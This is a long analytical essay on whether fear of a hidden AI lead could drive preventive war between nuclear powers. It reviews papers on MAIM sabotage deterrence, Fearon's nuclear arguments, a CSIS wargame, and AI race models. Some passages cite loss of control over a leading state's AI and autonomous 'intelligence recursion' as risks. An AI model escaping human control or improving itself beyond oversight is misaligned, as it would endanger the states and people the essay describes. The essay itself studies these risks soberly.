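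Kreps assumes only partial openness, in which governments and rival companies can see published evaluations, the amount of computing power in use and some details of new models. Governments could check these by tracking chips and electricity use. She also hopes AGI itself would help prevent wars by forecasting how a crisis might unfold and giving rivals a shared picture of the risks. She admits that a state may end up worse off if it opens up and its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy.

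Kreps's argument about ambiguity fits the bargaining models, in which a rival that can see a lead knows what terms to accept. Her argument for speed is weaker. Rapid progress shortens the period of doubt, but it also makes power shift faster, and concessions can more easily make up for a slow shift. A rival that clearly sees a sudden lead coming may also prefer to attack first. Most of the signs that Kreps lists measure inputs or public models, so they would not reveal a better algorithm or a model that a laboratory had not released.

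Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, expect breakthroughs towards AGI to be fairly visible, because companies lead the work and profit from publicity. They see the difficulty elsewhere. Civilian and military AI look so alike that open progress in one can serve as cover for the other. They give two reasons why AI blurs the line:

- **Conversion is fast.** An army could retrain a civilian system, such as a network of farm drones, for reconnaissance or attack in hours instead of months.
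- **Physical signs disappear.** A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship.

To check what a model is for, inspectors would need to see its code, its training data and how its owner uses it. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspecting a model this closely would expose commercial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this problem the "dead zone" for arms control, and it is a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

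This is a strong answer to Kreps. A government could watch its rival's commercial models improve month by month and still not know whether its own chance of winning a war had changed. Public progress might even increase the government's fears, since it could not rule out the military uses that each new model would suggest.

Vaynman and Volpe think governments could choose to make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in underground silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so an observer could tell them apart. For AI, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military systems to carry digital watermarks, run on separate hardware or keep records of how they reach decisions. But a cheat could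 leave out the watermark, so the lack of one wouldn't prove that a system is civilian. Vaynman and Volpe would rely on audits and the threat of losing access to the cartel's technology to discourage cheating.

Vaynman and Volpe also say that such a cartel could work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long and members could gain little by cheating. They expected both conditions to hold because they thought the leading states would reach each milestone at nearly the same time. A government that already suspected another of having a large and lasting secret lead would have little reason to join.

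## Whether fear of a hidden AI lead could start a war between nuclear powers

The argument that a hidden AI lead could start a war rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the first state to build it decisive military power.
2. That state could hide how far ahead it is.
3. It cannot bind itself in advance not to use the power.
4. A rival that suspects such a lead may still be able to stop it by attacking.

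A rival that accepts all four premises may strike early, on suspicion alone. The third premise, which matters most, is an extreme form of the commitment problem behind preventive war. Governments keep treaties partly because they fear punishment, and a state with decisive power would no longer fear it. Secrecy makes the problem worse because the rival also has to guess how soon the shift in power will come.

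*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, also give rivals a reason to stop it. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence and arrive in a sudden leap, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. Rivals would therefore have to act before the project was finished.

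An all-out attack would bring on the destruction the attacker wanted to avoid. Katzke and Futerman think a limited attack on data centres and chip factories is more plausible, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. A government might launch such an attack believing it could contain the war that followed.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then it would not need to race. China might not attack because it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were dangerously close. Or the United States might hide its progress, which they think is unlikely to work because a rival can watch energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers. A rival can judge a project's size from these signs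 better than its progress, and Katzke and Futerman accept that spreading training over many sites could make a project harder to detect.

They conclude that both states would do better to hold back. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. But that result depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would have to be more than 50% sure that its rival was holding back, and that confidence would be hard to reach if the rival could be hiding a project.

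### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrent based on the same fear. Under what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that bids for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covertly spoiling a model's training to physically damaging data centres.

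The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before the dangerous capability exists, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat can deter even if the victim could never find out who carried out the sabotage.

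The threat depends on what states can see of each other's projects. A rival has to know where a project is and be able to reach it, which is fairly easy because the leading data centres are enormous and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. The rival also has to know when the project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Satellite images cannot show that, so enforcing this red line would require spies or inspectors inside the project.

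David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, argues that recursive AI self-improvement could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections estimate months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines. They also think vague red lines can work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is.

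Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push states to escalate early or by miscalculation. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. They blame these dangers on the race to superintelligence rather than on their proposal. That is a fair account of the motive, but a declared policy of sabotage gives a leading state another reason to hide its lead. They expect deterrence to eventually result in inspections, which both sides might prefer to an all-out race, but inspections would also show an attacker what to target.

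In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and doubted that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

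### Fearon's reply

Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI could change that only by making possible either a first strike that eliminated the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks both are unlikely. He uses "AGI" loosely, for anything from current models to superintelligence.

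A disarming strike would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stocks of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed in an operation nobody could test. If a plan had 1,000 essential steps and each was 99.9% reliable, it would work only about 37% of the time. Planners would not know how reliable each step was, and Fearon does not see how AI could estimate it. A cyberattack might disable the enemy's command systems, but probably only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

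The defender also has many ways to respond. It can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, communicate using printed tables of random codes and deploy decoys. A general can choose between plans by tossing a coin in private, and an AI would lack the information to predict the result. If an enemy's missile defences improved, a state could build missiles that change course unpredictably, hide weapons at sea or smuggle them into the enemy's country. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

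Fearon thinks that even a huge lead in wealth and weapons would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker state may outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Getting to AGI first would therefore give a state limited power over a nuclear-armed rival, so Fearon sees no reason to panic or attack a rival's AGI programme.

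He does not rule out war. If AI made a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed, the other side would take countermeasures, which could carry their own risks. In an intense crisis, each side might fear that the other was about to strike. AI could also help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But AI might also favour peace in one way, because a government that cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated its computer systems should be less confident about starting any complicated military operation.

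Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly expects little incentive for secrecy or preventive war unless leaders believe exaggerated claims about what AI can do. Weisiger argues from past wars that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deception, but it was still a gamble that could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. AI might find the best gamble available without making it safe.

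Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less reassured in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence, but they reply that a threat is not necessarily improbable just because it is hard to conceive of. They suggest that humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them.

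Secrecy also poses a problem for Fearon's argument, because a rival that suspects nothing would not take many of the countermeasures he describes. Still, the rival would already have submarines at sea, and the state with the hidden lead would be risking its own cities on an untested plan. Fearon therefore gives strong reasons to doubt that this state would deliberately strike first, but weaker reasons to doubt that a rival would attack because it feared such a strike.

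### The offer example with nuclear costs

In the running example, a secret advantage raises its holder's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose the expected damage to each side from war rises from 0.1 to 0.4 of the stakes. If a full nuclear exchange would do each side damage worth ten times the stakes, a 4% chance of one would account for the whole 0.4.

A holder with the advantage can expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 from war, and an ordinary one can expect 0.1. If the rival offers 0.4, the holder always accepts and the rival keeps 0.6. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when the holder is ordinary. When the advantage is real, the low offer leads to a war worth 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2 to the rival, which is worse than giving up the entire prize. If the rival believes with probability q that the advantage exists, the low offer brings it on average

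0.9 × (1 − q) − 0.2 × q = 0.9 − 1.1q.

This exceeds 0.6 only if q is below about 0.27. When war reduced each side's payoff by 0.1, the rival gambled whenever its suspicion was below 0.6.

A rival that puts the chance of a secret advantage at 40% would now make the safe offer, where previously it would have risked war. But if it puts the chance at 20%, it risks war in both versions, and if that estimate is accurate, the chance of war is 20% in both. The prospect of nuclear damage on this scale therefore gives no protection against a lead that the rival thinks unlikely, as it may if the holder has hidden it well. The danger disappears only when the damage to the holder from war would be at least 0.8, because even a holder with the advantage would then rather accept nothing than fight.

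A hidden lead that threatened the rival's second-strike force would remove much of the protection. Suppose the rival could no longer retaliate effectively, so war again cost the holder only 0.1 but still cost the rival 0.4. The holder could then expect 0.7 from war, so a safe offer would leave the rival with 0.3. The rival would gamble on a smaller offer if it put the probability of a hidden lead below about 0.55.

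### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right about what AI can do, leaders may not share his view. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close a state is to AGI than on how close other leaders believe it is. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

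AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) suggests that leaders may exaggerate the danger of falling behind in AI because they seem to think second place is worth nothing. In other arms competitions, countries that were behind still posed a threat. Germany launched 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 between 1908 and 1912 and could still threaten the British navy, and China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads against 3,700. According to the article, leaders probably would not tolerate being that far behind in AI.

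Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI programmes. Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, punishment makes it more costly, and reassurance makes the rival less afraid of what will happen if it does not attack. The earlier rule for striking on suspicion shows how they work, once it allows for attacks that fail. A rival gains from attacking when

suspicion × chance that the attack works × loss it would prevent > cost of attacking.

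Suppose the rival fears that it will lose everything at stake, valued at 1, if the programme succeeds. Suppose also that sabotage has a 50% chance of working and would do the rival 0.05 of harm, counting the risk of retaliation.

| Approach | What changes | The rival attacks if its suspicion is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% |
| Denial | The chance that sabotage works falls to 10% | 50% |
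| Punishment | The cost of attacking rises to 0.3 | 60% |
| Reassurance | The feared loss falls to 0.3 | 33% |

Denial includes defending, hardening and concealing data centres, and building spares. Most of this costs money up front, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Concealment can also raise the rival's suspicion of a hidden lead. If hiding a project cut the chance that sabotage would work from 50% to 25%, the rival would attack only if its suspicion were above 20%. But if hiding the project also raised that suspicion from 8% to 30%, the rival would attack when it would otherwise have waited.

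Threats of punishment are credible against large attacks, such as a missile bombardment, but weaker against sabotage that is too small to justify a major response or that the victim cannot trace. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's programme in return may not deter it either, since a state that is losing the race might be glad to see both programmes damaged.

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of desperation, because it could not accept the alternative. Reassurance could include sharing technology, being open about AI projects or even leaving data centres exposed to attack. He notes that the three approaches can conflict. A state cannot harden its data centres and also leave them exposed, and sharing technology may calm a rival but also help it attack. He advises the leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though he recognises that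 companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first and then try to make better use of it. In that case, stealing American research would serve China better than sabotaging it.

### Restraint, resilience and the triple risk

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also gather as much intelligence as it could, avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient. In his view, the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with a first strike, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) reverses this by making early attack a standing policy.

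Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would let one state seize control. If he is right, concessions could keep pace with the shift in power, but his plan looks less safe if progress is sudden. He admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to do much, and his resilience measures include hiding parts of the AI industry, which would make it harder for the other side to see a leap coming.

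Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They would add capabilities to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race to AGI. Its advantage is that this strategy does not depend on correctly judging how close a rival is to AGI.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks for a state racing to build AI. It may lose the race, start a war or lose control of the AI. They see reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the programme, and it is hard to imagine going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again, especially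 if a rival's AI were evidently improving itself very fast.

They also warn that because AI "escapes easy counting", two states could go to war, each expecting to win. One might enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already penetrated its computer systems.

The risk that the leading state will lose control of its AI gives a rival a further reason to attack. Promises of peaceful use cannot remove this risk, so even a state that trusts the leader's intentions may still fear its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to worry allies too. Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety, which would address that fear directly. They see little sign so far that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

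### When disclosure deters and when it provokes

A state with a hidden AI lead might reveal it to deter a rival from challenging it. Disclosure is most likely to work if the advantage is already complete, cannot be destroyed by an attack and still works after the rival learns of it. In the offer example with nuclear costs of 0.4 each, a rival that was sure of the advantage would offer 0.4 and avoid war. Disclosure helps most when the rival's suspicion is low, because the rival would otherwise gamble.

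Disclosure is more likely to provoke an attack if the lead is still growing and the rival can stop it without unbearable losses. In the first row of the table, a rival that sees an 8% chance that the programme exists waits, but it would attack if the leading state proved that the programme existed. The danger is greatest when the disclosure shows that the rival will soon lose its second-strike force, because the rival could then put very little trust in later promises of restraint.

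The lead may also be less dangerous than the rival fears. Suppose the rival sees a 40% chance of a programme that would make it lose everything at stake, valued at 1. Sabotage that works half the time would prevent an expected loss of 0.2 and bring a loss of only 0.05, so the rival attacks. If it learned that the lead was real but would make it lose only 0.05, sabotage would prevent an expected loss of just 0.025, and the rival would wait.

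To calm a rival in this way, the leading state would have to show that its AI cannot threaten the rival's nuclear forces, which is much harder than showing what the AI can do.

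## What experiments and models show about uncertainty over a rival's AI

Experiments can partly answer how leaders would react to not knowing a rival's strength in AI. In early 2023 the think tank CSIS ran a wargame on this question with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and it published the results in *Algorithmic Stability*. Two of the paper's three authors, Jensen and Atalan, also worked on the model of revealing weapons in a crisis.

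### The wargame

The players advised an invented country, Green State. Its treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike forces.

CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups in separate rooms and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI systems but not how much its armed forces and leaders relied on them.

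Purple's moves followed a script that escalated whatever the players did, though the players did not know this. The game had three rounds:

- **Crisis.** Each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 (mild) to 6 (severe).
- **Limited attack.** Purple fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, and four Green advisers died. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's military network it should hit.
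- **Wider war.** Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars, airfields and ports, destroyed a tenth of its air and naval forces, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

On most measures, knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure in the first round, and nobody relied on military options alone. The two groups also made choices of similar average severity, picked similar targets in the later rounds, and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

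But the two groups spread their first-round choices differently. The uninformed group chose level 3 responses, which CSIS describes as probing, 60% of the time (23 responses), compared with 36% (14) for the informed group. The informed group chose the mildest level ten times and the uninformed group four times. Informed players expected Purple's systems to notice weak signals, while uninformed players pushed harder to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. The uninformed group also used diplomacy more to find out what it was facing.

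CSIS does not report a significance test for the gap in probing. If the responses were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. But each player made three choices, so the responses were not independent, and a gap could have appeared at any of six levels, not just level 3.

The groups differed most clearly in the last round, when informed players favoured limited strikes that left both sides a way out, while uninformed players chose significantly more aggressive, though still non-nuclear, responses. The uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", using greater force to make up for what they did not know.

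### Small groups and a scripted enemy

With about 14 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed real effects. If a quarter of informed players and half of uninformed ones would choose a harsh response, an experiment of this size would fail to find a significant difference roughly 70% of the time. The null results therefore do not support CSIS's broader conclusion that AI will leave strategy largely unchanged.

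The one statistically significant result needs caution too. CSIS describes at least six comparisons between the groups. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will look significant even if the groups don't really differ. The players also talked to each other before choosing, so one persuasive player could have swayed everyone in the room.

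The game's script had Purple escalate in every case, so the game measured how players fight once a war has begun. It could not show whether the uninformed group's probing would have started a war or prevented one. CSIS does think such probing could be dangerous, because a state that tests its rival to reduce its uncertainty may provoke the rival.

The informed group learned that the two sides' AI was roughly balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of knowing from the effect of getting good news. Players who learned that Purple was far ahead might have reacted more aggressively than those who knew nothing. CSIS recommends further games with different levels of AI, more players, and more people from outside the United States. The game is also nearly four years old and concerned software that helps armed forces process information and advises their leaders, not AI strong enough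 to shift the balance of power.

The main limit of this evidence on secret advantages is that the uninformed players knew they lacked information about the rival's AI. Their behaviour modestly supports the argument in Kreps and colleagues that ambiguity about a rival's AI is dangerous. A state that did not suspect a rival's secret lead would be more like the informed group in its confidence that it understood the balance, but it would be wrong. It might respond with the same restraint, or refuse terms it should accept. In a better test, players would be told that the two sides' AI was equal when the rival's was far ahead, and would learn the truth in a later round.

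### Races in which the danger is an accident

Formal models can include leads of any size, but many measure something other than war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and decides how many precautions to take. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then either works or causes a disaster, and disaster is more likely if the winner took fewer precautions.

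The model compares teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams. "Enmity" is 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and 0.5 if it values a rival's success half as much as its own. "Range of skill" is the largest possible gap in skill relative to what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

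| Enmity | Range of skill | Disaster risk if teams know nobody's skill | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind gains less by taking risks. When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones skip precautions, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When everyone's skill is public, close races are dangerous because the leader drops precautions to stay ahead, while a leader with a large lead can be careful and still win. Making skill public can therefore raise or lower the risk of disaster.

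Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the model so that the better performer does not always win. The contestants are now states, and if their performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

In the model, m measures how decisive a lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins about 60% of the time when m is 2 and about 98% of the time when m is 20. Public information is riskier than private information only when m is high. In the paper's main illustration, the threshold is about m = 6, at which a state with that lead wins 77% of the time. At lower values, luck matters more, and states that can see they are close have less reason to cut corners.

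Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa's nuclear programme as an example of a hidden advance that set off no race. South Africa had six weapons by 1990, but its rivals did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this case with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. The United States had given its own satellite programme low priority, but it put a satellite in orbit within four months. Sputnik could equally show what happens when a state suddenly reveals a lead that its rival had underestimated. Neither case ended in the kind of disaster the model describes, so the two cases are more useful as illustrations of how states race than as tests of the model's predictions about risk.

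These results about openness do not apply directly to war. Emery-Xu and colleagues set aside the danger that a rival will attack to stop a shift in power. They also think bargaining over shares of a prize poorly describes a race whose winner may gain so much.

Openness can lower the risk of war while raising the risk of an AI accident, or do the reverse. Two states that can see they are nearly even may neglect safety, which makes an accident more likely. But they also agree on their odds in a war, which makes a settlement easier. If one state is visibly far ahead, it can take precautions without losing its lead, and the other may give up the race. Yet if that lead is still growing, the state that is behind may decide to attack before it falls further behind.

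### Hidden progress and hidden restraint

Information can also let rivals hold each other to a slower pace of AI development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that profit from more capable AI but risk a disaster if it advances faster than safety research. Each firm releases its newest models after a fixed delay, and the other firm can't see them until then.

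In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead before its rival reacts. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, however quickly a rival would react. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one however slow the reaction would be. At risks in between, they can sustain one only if the reaction would be quick. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the outcome they study is a shared disaster, and neither side in the model can attack the other.

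*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot see whether their rival has stopped developing its AI. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stops falls behind long before its rival notices and follows. Faster detection usually helps. But when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, a modest improvement can make matters worse. Each firm then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Detection has to become much faster before an early stop is stable again.

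A developer may also unintentionally reveal that it is ahead. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has found a danger in its own AI and can publish proof of it. The proof helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects are more likely to find such dangers. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, and they withhold the proof more often.

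Suppose the competitor believes that 60% of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and it gains by speeding up only if the laboratory it faces is more than 50% likely to be advanced. If it speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. When publishing a warning is worth 2 to a laboratory, before subtracting the cost of preparing it, the competitor speeds up after half of all warnings. If a subsidy raises that value to 3, laboratories publish 50% more warnings, but the competitor speeds up after 75% of them.

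Ding gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

The model measures how often a competitor speeds up and how that affects the risk of an accident. If the only reward for a warning is the protection it brings, voluntary warnings reduce that risk even though some lead a competitor to speed up. The more useful result for governments is that a state which never reports dangers in its AI may have found none, or may be far enough ahead to have a strong reason to hide them.

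### Models that include conflict

RAND's models are about states and include war to different degrees. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both suffer a shared loss. That loss covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers, so the model cannot separate the risk of war from the other risks.

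Suppose being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. If two countries make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, its chance rises to 75%, an expected gain of 0.25 × 8 = 2. When the shared loss from accelerating is below 2, both countries accelerate, whatever each expects the other to do. When the loss is 3, each prefers to go slowly if it expects the other to do so.

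Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the payoffs and odds, so each hides only its current choice. In this model, a secret programme would appear as a suspicion that the other country is already accelerating. With a shared cost of 3, a country that goes slowly gains 1 if the other does too, but loses 2 if the other is secretly accelerating, so it should go slowly only if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is below one third. Abraham and colleagues therefore strongly emphasise ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

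*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to the question of war. In Root's basic game, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. He then adds repeated play, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from a breakthrough. Each addition makes the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when both countries also face growing shared risks, such as misuse or the spread of the technology. Root analyzes which strategies are stable and does not estimate how likely war is.

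*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models preventive conflict directly. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage from AI, and its rival must decide whether to attack first without knowing whether that state would use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. The leading state tries to signal that it would hold back. The model is adapted from work by Fearon and Powell but reverses Fearon's usual problem, in which a state tries to show that it is willing to fight.

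In this model, the rival knows how strong the leading state will become but not what it intends. If the lead were secret, the rival would also be unsure whether it existed. Suppose an attack would reduce the rival's payoff by 0.15 and would certainly prevent a loss of 1 if the lead were real and the leading state meant to exploit it. If the rival thinks a lead is 40% likely, it attacks only if it also thinks the leading state is more than 37.5% likely to exploit one. If the lead is proven, that threshold falls to 15%, so the leading state would have to give much stronger evidence of restraint to keep the peace.
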